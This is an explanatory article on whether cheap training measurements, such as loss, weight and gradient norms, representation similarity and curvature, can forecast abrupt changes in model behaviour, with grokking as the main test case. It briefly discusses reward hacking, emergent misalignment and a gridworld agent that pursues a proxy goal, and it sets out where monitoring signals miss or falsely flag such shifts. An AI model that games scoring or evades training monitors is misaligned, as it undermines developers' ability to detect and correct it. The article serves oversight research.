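# Cheap training measurements as early warning of qualitative changes in AI behaviour

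## What can be measured cheaply during training, and what a warning must do

Training telemetry is the numbers that developers can record with little extra computation while a neural network trains, such as its error on the training examples, the overall size of its parameters, and the size of the gradients used to adjust them. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) uses the term in this sense. In some experiments, such numbers shifted before a network's abilities changed abruptly. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. If something similar held for large language models, the companies that train them might get early warning of an alignment-relevant shift, meaning an abrupt change in whether a model does what its developers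 intend. One such shift would be the start of reward hacking, when a model begins to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

### How a network trains

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes them in small steps. At each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In the documentation of a small personal project, *ckpt and eval*, the logged loss at step 256 is 8.0160. Since e to the power 8.016 is about 3,029, the model's predictions at that step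 were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 3,029 equally likely tokens.

The backward pass then works out the gradient, which holds one slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The update moves each weight the other way. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, write the simplest version as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gradient

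where θ stands for all the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Developers commonly add weight decay, a small pull on every weight towards zero. Large models mostly train with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step separately for each weight. From time to time the program saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model at that moment, so that a run can resume after a crash. The same copies let developers test the model as it stood.

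A language model usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This stage takes most of the computation, over 90% for the open model OLMo-2. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers or actions, a scorer rewards some of them, and the updates make the rewarded ones more likely. Training measurements are harder to interpret in this last stage because the model's own outputs are the training data, and they change as the model changes.

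### The candidate signals, from cheapest to dearest

The cheapest signals are single numbers that the program already has in memory. Besides the loss, the two common ones are the weight norm and the gradient norm. Each is the square root of a sum of squares:

weight norm = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)  gradient norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

A network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. If the gradient at some step is (0.6, −0.8), the gradient norm is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to 2.94 and 4.08, and the weight norm grows to 5.03. If weight decay of strength 0.1 is also applied, the weights move to 2.91 and 4.04 instead, and the norm shrinks to 4.98. Whether the weight norm grows or shrinks therefore depends on the decay setting as well as on what the network is learning, which is one reason a threshold from one run may not suit another.

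Logging the gradient norm often takes no extra computation. Many training programs "clip" gradients, shortening any that are too long, and the standard clipping function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, returns the total gradient norm. For weight norms, *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists a value for each layer and a value for the whole model, which is the square root of the sum of the squared layer values.

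Statistics on probe inputs take the next least compute. Probe inputs are a fixed set of examples that the developer runs through the network at intervals, and each reading takes some forward passes. The developer can record the loss on the probes or how the network processes them internally. One internal measure is attention entropy. A transformer, the usual design for language models, spreads weights αᵢ that sum to one over the tokens it is reading. *The post-training instrument cluster* (Von Csefalvay, 2025) gives the entropy as −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is zero when all the attention falls on one token and log n when it falls evenly on n tokens.

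Another internal measure compares representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in a layer. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Run the same probes through an earlier and a later checkpoint. Write the activity of a layer as a matrix with one row per probe and one column per neuron, X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

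CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is again the root of the summed squares of all entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) reads the result as the cosine of an angle between two tables, each holding the similarity of every probe to every other. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose one neuron's earlier activities on three probes, X, are −1, 0 and 1. If its later activities, Y, are −2, 0 and 2, then YᵀX = 4, XᵀX = 2 and YᵀY = 8, so CKA = 16/(2 × 8) = 1. The activity has doubled, but its pattern across the probes is the same. If the later activities are instead −1, 1 and 0, the values for the last two probes have swapped. Then YᵀX = 1 and YᵀY = 2, so CKA = 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

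CKA does not change when a layer's activity is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it can change under other invertible linear transformations. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two full-rank representations when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are probes. This would apply to a developer using a few hundred probes on a layer of several thousand neurons.

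The signals that take the most compute to measure describe the loss landscape, which is how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different. Sharpness is the curvature of this landscape in the direction where it curves most. It affects stability: in plain gradient descent, the loss starts to climb once the learning rate exceeds about 2 divided by the sharpness. The usual calculation needs second derivatives and can take hundreds of iterations. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a search along the direction of the optimiser's next step. The search doubles or halves the step size until the loss just begins to rise, then narrows down the critical value. The resulting measure, "critical sharpness", needs only forward passes, so it takes about as much compute as the probe statistics.

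The local learning coefficient has no such shortcut yet. It measures how many ways the weights can shift without affecting the loss, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks it through training to study stages of development. To estimate it, a program shifts the weights over hundreds of steps, keeping them near their current values, and averages the rise in loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports that this takes about one hour on a specialised chip per training run for a small transformer. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) needed several hours for a single estimate on a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also warn that their estimates are unrealistic, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, so only comparisons within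 one run are of much use.

| Signal | Extra work per reading | A measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, weight norm, gradient norm | Almost none | 39 KiB to store 10,000 readings, against 559 MiB for the weights themselves, in a classifier with about 14,700 weights (Karlov and Kravatskiy) |
| Loss, attention entropy or CKA on probe inputs | Some forward passes | 7 milliseconds for one loss reading in a small text model (Karlov and Kravatskiy) |
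| Critical sharpness | 5–6 forward passes | Practical up to 7 billion parameters (Kalra and colleagues) |
| Sharpness from second derivatives | Up to hundreds of iterations | Most studies stay near 10 million parameters (Kalra and colleagues) |
| Local learning coefficient | Hundreds of steps of sampling | About 3.5 hours on one H200 processor at 6.9 billion parameters (Urdshals and colleagues) |

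### What counts as a warning

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase transition as a point in training before and after which a model's properties and behaviours differ substantially. Much of the work it groups under that term concerns internal properties that a user might never notice, such as sharpness that grows and then levels off. Below, "qualitative change" refers more narrowly to a change in kind, over a short stretch of training, in what a model can do or tends to do.

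An early-warning signal is a measurement that crosses a preset threshold before a qualitative change shows up in ordinary tests of behaviour. The lead time is the number of training steps between this alarm and the change. We can score a signal by sorting the runs into four groups. The counts below are invented and cover 100 runs, 10 of which contain a change.

| | A change follows | No change follows |
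|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 hits | 9 false alarms |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 81 quiet runs |

The miss rate is the share of real changes that had no alarm before them, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is how often an alarm occurs with no change after it, here 9 times in the 90 uneventful runs, or 0.1 per run. A single long run has no natural count of quiet moments, so researchers often report false alarms per 10,000 steps instead. A rate that looks low in this unit can still mean many false alarms, since two per 10,000 steps add up to 200 over a million steps. The chance that a given alarm is real depends on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and on how often changes happen.

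Both rates also depend on the scoring window. In their tests on loss spikes (sharp, usually temporary jumps in the loss), Karlov and Kravatskiy count an alarm as correct only if it comes in the 500 steps before the spike. An alarm 600 steps ahead counts as false, even if the same instability caused it. Five hundred steps can also pass quickly. In the log from *ckpt and eval*, 256 steps took 53 seconds, so 500 would take under two minutes. That is enough time for a program to save a checkpoint or pause the run, but not for a team to meet and discuss the alarm.

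### Forecasting, detecting and locating

Researchers use telemetry for three jobs, and a signal that is good at one can be useless for another.

Forecasting means raising the alarm before the change, using only data recorded up to that point. Only forecasting gives a positive lead time. Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 small image classifiers for 15 passes through the data and predicted their final accuracy from the training settings and measurements from the first five passes. The predictions explained 92–99% of the variance. Gradient and weight statistics improved on the loss and accuracy curves in every setting, though sometimes by a negligible amount. This work forecasts how well a run will end, but it does not show that telemetry can anticipate a new kind of behaviour.

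Detecting means noticing a change that has already begun. Forgather's *divergence detection*, a documentation page for an open-source training program, gives the example of a loss that jumps from 3.8 to 9.7, which the program flags within about 96 steps. Karlov and Kravatskiy also ran detection tests, in which they froze or pruned parts of a network partway through training. They counted an alarm as a success if it came within 5,000 steps after the intervention. In one run they froze most of the network at step 4,000 and the alarm came at step 5,000, which is a successful detection but would be too late for a forecast.

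Locating a change means finding out afterwards when it happened, using the full record of the run. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of saved states from image classifiers and found that one network's path through training turned at about step 2,500. The comparison needs states from later in the run, so nobody could have made it at step 2,500. *Leap+Verify* (2026) notes that earlier work on training phases relied on compute-heavy curvature calculations or on analysis of the weights after the fact.

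A bend in a training signal near a jump in a test score is a warning only if the bend came first, the calculation used no later data, and someone fixed the threshold before seeing the outcome. Confusion usually starts when people plot the signal and the score together after the run, because a bend near a jump can look like a warning even when it doesn't meet these conditions. In grokking experiments, for example, the weight norm typically shifts at or after the moment the network starts to generalise, according to *ILDR* (2026), so it is a fair marker for locating grokking but poor for forecasting it.

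### Why not just test the checkpoints?

Many labs test their models' behaviour directly, on a schedule, during training. *mid training evals*, a documentation page from the training platform Inference.net, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model answers a set of test prompts at each checkpoint and a second language model grades the answers. An indirect signal is useful only if it adds something to these direct tests.

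Developers could save money if quick measurements showed them when to run expensive tests. Karlov and Kravatskiy tried this on a small model that compresses sentences into a code. As a training penalty rose and fell, the model repeatedly stopped storing information about the sentence in its code and then started again, 41 times in the evaluation runs. A direct check for this took 209 milliseconds. With six checks allowed, checks triggered by a statistic of the loss caught 18 of the 41 events, while evenly spaced checks caught 12. With 12 checks, the triggered ones caught 28 and the evenly spaced ones 38, and with 24 checks they caught 36 and 40. When 12 checks were allowed, the quick measurements also took 51 of the 55 seconds spent on monitoring, enough time for about 240 direct checks. This time comparison would be different for measurements that are already logged, or for a large model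 whose direct tests involve hours of work on long tasks. But the experiment shows that evenly spaced checks are a serious alternative to triggered ones.

Telemetry also covers the gaps between tests. If a model is tested every 1,000 steps and changes ten steps after a test, it will train for another 990 steps before the next test can detect the change, and late discovery is expensive. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes restarting a 3-billion-parameter model's training run after a trillion tokens, and a subtle software bug that damaged training.

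The last reason is that direct tests cover only the behaviours somebody thought to test, whereas a weight norm or a CKA score does not depend on anyone's list. This reason is the most relevant to alignment and the hardest to back with data. Loss and gradient norm are the two most commonly logged scalars, but Von Csefalvay recalls fine-tuning runs in which the loss kept falling and the gradient norm looked perfect until the quality of the model's text collapsed. The only hint was a slight shift in attention entropy, which nobody was watching. This is one practitioner's recollection, without figures. Such signals also cannot identify which behaviour has changed, so someone still has to read the model's outputs after an alarm. Von Csefalvay recommends sampling outputs throughout training, whether or not there has been an alarm.

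## Theory: which changes should announce themselves

A training measurement can give early warning only if something in the network starts to change before its behaviour does. Whether that happens depends on how the change comes about. Physicists, climate scientists and ecologists have studied the same problem in other systems that shift abruptly, such as lakes that turn from clear to murky. Their theory predicts a warning when the current state gradually loses stability, but much less warning when a system jumps from one stable state to another.

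### Recovery slows as a minimum flattens

Take a loss that depends on a single weight, x. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, and close to the minimum the slope grows in proportion to the distance from it. The constant of proportionality is the curvature, k. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies the distance from the minimum by

a = 1 − ηk

If a is 0.9, a small nudge away from the minimum shrinks by 10% at every step.

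As the minimum flattens, k falls towards zero, a rises towards 1, and each nudge takes longer to fade. This is called critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to the physics of magnets. In their general form of the rule, the recovery time is 1 divided by the rate at which the slowest-fading disturbance fades.

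Nobody has to nudge the system on purpose, because random noise does so all the time. When recovery is slow, the nudges pile up and the variance of x grows. Each reading also resembles the one before it more closely, so the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings) grows too. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the formulas. If the noise has variance σ² at each step, the recovery time is −1/ln a and the variance of x is σ²/(1 − a²). The autocorrelation in this simple case is a itself. With a learning rate of 0.1 and σ² = 1, the numbers are:

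| Curvature k | Autocorrelation a | Steps for a nudge to shrink to 37% | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 99.5 | 50.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 999.5 | 500.3 |

The average of x stays at the minimum throughout, so a plot of the average alone would show no change even after the variance had risen almost 400-fold.

### A jump between two minima

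Consider instead a loss with two minima:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx

When h is 0, the minima at −1 and 1 are equally deep, and each has a curvature of 2. If h rises slightly above 0, the right-hand minimum becomes the deeper one. A system that always occupied the deepest minimum would then jump from −1 to 1. The minimum it left would still have a curvature of about 2, so the system's variance and autocorrelation would look normal until the jump. Physicists call this a first-order transition and the gradual kind second-order.

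In practice, a hump separates the two minima. If the noise is weak, the system stays on the left while h keeps rising, and the left-hand minimum does flatten. Its curvature falls from 0.86 when h is 0.3 to 0.19 when h is 0.38, and reaches zero at about 0.385, where the minimum disappears in what mathematicians call a fold. So slowing down can precede an abrupt jump, as long as the system stays in its old state until the minimum has almost disappeared. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress this for ecosystems, because ecologists usually model a collapse as a fold. The usual slowing need not appear if strong noise, a sudden shock or a very quick change in conditions triggers the jump first.

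Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that near a fold the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance, while the height of the hump that holds the system in place falls with the 3/2 power of that distance. Moving four times closer to the fold halves the recovery rate but cuts the hump to an eighth of its height. Noise can therefore carry the system over the hump when recovery has slowed only modestly, which limits the warning. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* also predicts that noisy systems will leave their current state before they reach the fold, and concludes that missed alarms are unavoidable.

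Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when no threshold is near. Chekroun and Lucarini analyse a two-variable system whose recovery rates never change. As they turned up one setting, the variance grew about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997, a stronger apparent warning than a real approach to a fold produces. The two directions along which disturbances fade become nearly parallel, so the system amplifies noise for a while before it dies away. To check for this, they multiply the slowest recovery rate by the variance and divide by the rate at which noise supplies variance. The result is 1 for the single-weight example in continuous time. It cannot exceed 1 for any system whose random motion looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, so a higher value shows that this kind of amplification is present. The check is harder to use on a network with billions of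 weights, because somebody would first have to estimate its slowest recovery rate.

Ecologists have run into related problems. Slowing also comes before some changes that involve no sudden shift, according to *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes*. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) report that detectors trained on one simulated system sometimes did no better than chance on another.

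### Training is not a system at rest

Chekroun and Lucarini list three assumptions behind the classical theory: the system fluctuates around a fixed point, the slowing is visible in whatever quantity someone measures, and the old state ends because it loses stability, not because noise pushes the system out of it. The first assumption is doubtful for a neural network, because training is meant to move the weights to a different point.

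To test how a network responds to a small perturbation, Zhou and colleagues trained two identical image classifiers on the same examples in the same order, and at some step changed the weights of one by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. In the design whose training path turned at about step 2,500, a perturbation before the turn led the two networks to different solutions, separated by a barrier of high loss. A later perturbation had far less effect. Early in training, then, the perturbation grew instead of dying away, so there was no recovery that could slow down. Later in training, it is more reasonable to picture the network as moving around within a valley, although Zhou and colleagues found that even then its response to training kept changing within a narrow range of directions.

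Curvature also often rises instead of falling, then levels off near a critical threshold. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 19.9, the formula a = 1 − ηk gives an autocorrelation of −0.99, because x overshoots the minimum at each step. The variance is 50, the same as for a curvature of 0.1. An alarm set for rising autocorrelation would miss this instability. A large network has steep and flat directions at once, and a single number such as the loss mixes them.

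Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which can produce a false warning. If the curvature stays at 1 and the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the autocorrelation rises from 0.9 to 0.99 even though the landscape hasn't changed. The variance meanwhile falls from 5.3 to 0.5, because smaller steps also shrink the noise from the gradients. A monitor would have to correct for the learning rate schedule before it could interpret either number, and Adam's separate step sizes complicate this further. The speed of a change matters too. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports that when a controlling parameter moves at a finite speed, the transition comes later than the static theory predicts, and noise makes its timing highly variable.

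Both classical pictures have rough counterparts in training. A network may drift across a broad, nearly flat region until some small structure begins to reinforce itself, which resembles the gradual kind of change. Or it may have to reach a narrow downhill valley, after which progress is fast, which resembles the abrupt kind. Neither makes rising variance and autocorrelation a reliable warning for training as a whole. A better prospect for early warning is that part of the change may already be under way before it shows in the test score.

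### Progress that the score hides

Some changes look sudden only because of how they are measured. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model's chance of getting each one right improves steadily. At 50% per token, the model completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, at 95% 60% of the time, and at 99% 90% of the time. A plot of the completion rate stays near zero and then rises steeply. Recording the probability of each correct token reveals the steady improvement and takes only forward passes.

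In other cases a component has to form before the ability can work. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it. In transformers, induction depends on an attention head (one of the units that select which tokens to read from) that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The previous-token head crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, about 15% of the training run. The best threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, was equally good at ranking the runs by when copying would appear, but it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so the loss was detecting the change as it happened.

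A component can also form for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to predict. Howe built a second artificial language in which the previous token was useful in its own right, and trained ten models in which induction could not develop. The previous-token alarm still went off in all ten. Requiring an early rise in copying behaviour at the same evaluation removed these false alarms, but this fix depends on knowing in advance which ability to look for.

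Hidden progress can give early warning only if someone knows which component to look for, and Howe concedes that for most capabilities of concern nobody does. There is also no reason to expect hidden progress when a model already has all the parts and training only changes which ones it uses. This second case matters for alignment because a model that can already write both honest solutions and ones that exploit the scoring may need only a shift in preference to start reward hacking.

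### Losses that fluctuate together

One way to detect a new ability without a known component is to look for examples whose losses change together. A new ability changes the loss on many examples at once, unlike memorising a single example. If training begins to move the weights along a direction that affects a whole group of examples, their losses should start to fluctuate together, possibly before they fall noticeably.

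Hennick and Corlouer (2026) turned this into a signal in the preprint *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. The program records the loss on each probe input separately, keeps a sliding window of recent readings and calculates their covariance matrix, a table that shows how each pair of losses varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, give the amount of fluctuation along each independent pattern. Two summaries follow:

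spectral heat capacity = variance of the eigenvalues

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the losses of three probes fluctuate independently, each with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1. The heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 3, since three patterns are active. If the three losses instead rise and fall in lockstep, each with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. The heat capacity rises to 2 and the participation ratio drops to 1. The total variance is 3 in both cases, so only the coordination between the losses has changed.

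The heat capacity is the proposed warning signal, and the participation ratio describes the kind of change. If the heat capacity rises first, one direction probably dominates at the start. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions are becoming less constrained together before one dominates.

Hennick and Corlouer tried the signal on four changes that they could reproduce and date independently: learning in deep linear networks (networks with no non-linear steps), grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on flawed data makes a model broadly harmful. They report detecting all four early without tuning. That range is encouraging for a signal that needs only forward passes. But in each case they already knew that a change would occur and roughly where to look. Howe points out that the preprint gives no lead time, no false-alarm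 rate and no comparison with simpler signals.

Howe's own experience is a reason to want those numbers. Another label-free spectral probe had reached a lead time of 34,200 steps in grokking experiments. But in a confirmation test with criteria fixed beforehand, it raised alarms on new runs that could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting the experimenters' interventions rather than the approaching ability.

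The covariance signal should give some false alarms too, based on simple arithmetic. If every loss fluctuates twice as widely, perhaps because the learning rate went up, each eigenvalue grows fourfold and the heat capacity 16-fold, even though the losses are no more coordinated than before. The participation ratio does not change. Ordinary learning can also make losses vary together if they all drift downwards within the window and the program doesn't remove the trend first.

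The signal can miss a change that doesn't affect any of the probe examples. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because probes made of ordinary text might not detect a model that starts to behave differently only on tasks with exploitable scoring. The developer doesn't have to name the new behaviour, but still has to choose examples on which it would affect the signal.

### A ratio for when groups can form

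Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looks at a network's representations, also called hidden states, and asks when they become spread out enough to fall into groups. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to the network. It trains alongside the network without influencing it, and it has several cluster centres (ten in the main comparisons) and one shared precision, β, which is 1 divided by the variance it assumes within each cluster. The theory starts with all the centres at the average of the hidden states and finds the precision at which that arrangement becomes unstable:

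β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the hidden states in any direction)

Suppose the largest variance is 4, so β_c is 0.25. In the direction of that variance, the curvature of the clustering model's loss is proportional to β(1 − 4β). At β = 0.2 the curvature is positive and the centres stay together. At 0.25 it is zero, and at 0.3 it is negative, so even slight noise drives the centres apart. This is the flattening minimum again, but in the clustering model's loss rather than the network's. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, and groups can form when it exceeds 1.

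The crossing gives little indication of when a change in behaviour will follow. In Yang's grokking experiments, it occurred near step 37, while generalisation came at about step 8,900. The theory allows for such a delay, since a system can linger close to an unstable point. The crossing came just as early in three runs that never generalised, so an alarm at that point would have been false in those runs.

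In tests on image networks, Yang used the ratio differently, comparing disturbed runs with a healthy one. The networks learned from unlabelled pictures for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. In one run, Yang removed a part of the training method that keeps the outputs distinct. The ratio diverged from the healthy run's at epoch 2, and the quality of the network's groupings diverged at epoch 10. By the end, the disturbed network grouped about 25% of the pictures correctly, against 55% for the healthy one. In another run, Yang reduced the batch size from 256 to 32. The ratio again diverged at epoch 2, but this network ended up better than the healthy one, grouping about 70% of the pictures correctly.

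An early separation can therefore precede an improvement. A developer who stopped the run at the alarm would have discarded the best of these models. The evidence is also weak, because each condition had only one run and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results. The comparison needs a matching healthy run, which a company training one very large model usually won't have.

Language models pose a further difficulty. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the variance of the hidden states in the widest direction was about 380 times the average. A clustering model attached to these states starts above the crossing, so no crossing is visible. Yang got around this by freezing the language model and training a sparse autoencoder on its hidden states. This helper network re-expresses each state as a small number of active features. The crossing then appeared, with its onset at about step 261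 of 20,000. By step 1,000, Yang could rank the features by how consistently each responded to one part of speech, such as nouns. The features in the top tenth of that ranking reached a consistency of 0.82 by the end of training, and those in the bottom tenth reached 0.47, where chance would give 0.22. This is a real forecast, but it concerns only the features of the helper network, because the language model was frozen.

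β_c depends only on the widest direction, so a new distinction in a narrow direction could leave it unchanged. A rare harmful tendency might well occupy such a direction. Yang's theory does predict later splits within existing groups, each with its own threshold, but Yang has not yet tested these predictions in sparse autoencoders.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient takes far more computation than either signal, but it has a fuller theory behind it, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. This theory covers models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. If the loss near a minimum is w², it stays below 0.0001 for values of w between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The width of the range is proportional to the allowed loss raised to the power 1/2 in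 the first case and 1/4 in the second, and these exponents are the local learning coefficients. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weights are nearly as good, and such a solution is considered simpler in the theory.

The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights against n examples. To leading order, it favours the region with the lowest value of

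n × loss + λ log n

where λ is the coefficient. Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient lower by 5. The simpler solution wins until n/log n reaches 500, at about 4,170 examples, and then the preference switches to the more accurate one. Neither minimum has to flatten for this to happen. A measurement at the current weights also reveals nothing about the rival solution, which the network has not reached. On this account the coefficient should mark a transition well and forecast it poorly.

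The experiments fit that expectation. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* followed a two-layer language model and divided its training into stages at the turning points of the coefficient's curve. Most of the stages coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour, which supports using the coefficient to map development. But identifying a turning point requires readings from both sides of it, so the method locates changes only after they have happened.

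*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a grid. In the main set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Next it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The mean coefficient was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimates jumped as the regret, the gap between the mouse's expected reward and the best possible, dropped.

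The second phase is a small example of a misaligned policy, since the mouse heads for the corner when its designers presumably wanted it to head for the cheese. The coefficient alone, like other indirect signals, would not have revealed this. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how closely gradient descent follows the idealised learner, so the theory can guide what to look for but cannot guarantee that it will appear.

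In the third phase, the coefficient drifted down in every run while the mouse's behaviour barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the drift to training settling on simpler versions of the same policy. A monitor for qualitative changes in behaviour would raise a false alarm if it flagged this drift.

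## Small networks that generalise late: the most studied test case

Most proposed early-warning signals for neural networks come from experiments on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The change is sudden enough to time, a run can take minutes, and the experimenter can usually prevent the change by altering one setting. Several signals move hundreds or thousands of steps before a network generalises. It is much less clear whether they also move when a network never generalises, because few of the studies counted these false alarms.

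### The standard experiment

The network takes two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 96, and learns to output (a + b) mod 97, the remainder after dividing their sum by 97. For 60 and 50, the answer is 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. The experimenter trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest.

Power and colleagues described grokking on tasks of this kind in 2022. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) follows their set-up. A two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights trains on half the questions, in batches of 512, with a weight decay of 1.0. On addition, it reaches 90% accuracy on the test questions at about step 2,900, long after it has fitted the training questions.

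The delay can be much longer. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a simpler network, without attention, on a fifth of the questions. The network fitted these by about step 1,000, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed around 20% for thousands of steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000. The full 400,000-step run took about ten minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, so researchers can repeat such experiments dozens of times.

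A network can fit the training questions by memorising thousands of separate answers or by learning a general method. Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method in 2023. The network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation, as on a clock face, so that 97 lands back on 0. The researchers also found measures of this circuit that improve smoothly before test accuracy jumps. The signals below are meant to detect the change without requiring knowledge of the method.

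Weight decay steadily pulls a network's weights towards zero, which gradually favours the general method because it needs smaller weights. The useful range can be narrow. In one of Manir and Rupa's networks, a weight decay of 0.001 led to generalisation in all three runs. At 0.00001 the network memorised the training questions but did not generalise within 400,000 steps, and at 0.002 it could not fit the training questions.

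Training without weight decay is an easy way to produce runs that don't grok, which can be used to test an alarm for false positives. But these runs differ from normal runs in many ways besides their outcome, so an alarm that doesn't go off may only be responding to the weight decay setting.

### Weight norm: cause, correlate or late consequence

In an early explanation of grokking, Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network generalises once its weights are small enough. In their account, memorising raises the weight norm, and weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network uses the general method instead. If so, a developer could estimate when the change will come by tracking the norm, which takes almost no extra computation to measure.

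Manir and Rupa found some support for this. They trained five networks of the same width but with different designs, activation functions (the non-linear step inside each neuron) and weight decay. The networks generalised between 12,000 and 180,000 steps after fitting the training questions. Their weight norm, measured as the typical size of a single weight, was similar in all five when they generalised, at 0.0219 ± 0.0032.

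Each configuration had only one run, and all five generalised, so the experiment could not show whether a network can reach that norm without generalising. A sixth network, half as wide, generalised at a norm of 0.0695, so an alarm set at 0.022 would have gone off too late, if at all.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the norm directly. They used a two-layer network without attention that added numbers modulo 59. Without this intervention, the network generalised at a norm of about 54.6. In the controlled runs, they let the network memorise and then rescaled all the weights after every update to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives the median, over 16 runs, of the number of steps the network took to generalise.

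| Held norm, relative to its natural value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every norm in the table, so grokking does not require one particular value. But the higher the norm, the longer the wait. Truong and colleagues fitted the law

steps to generalise ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

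where ρ is the relative norm in the first column. Raising ρ by 0.15 should multiply the wait by e^1.125, or about 3.1. The first two increases at the lower learning rate multiplied it by 2.7 and 3.3. Beyond a relative norm of about 1.25, the wait grew more slowly than the formula predicts. The learning rate mattered less: an eightfold increase shortened the wait by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2.

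A single rescaling had little effect because the optimiser soon reversed it. A high norm delays generalisation only if it persists. In ordinary runs, the norm at grokking looks like a threshold because weight decay lowers it at a fairly regular pace, so the norm is similar each time a network generalises.

Other researchers have seen grokking while the norm rises. Truong and colleagues report that Golechha found this on handwritten digits and film reviews, without weight decay, and concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favour properties other than a small norm, such as having many weights at zero, and the norm often grew while the network generalised. An alarm for a falling norm would miss these cases.

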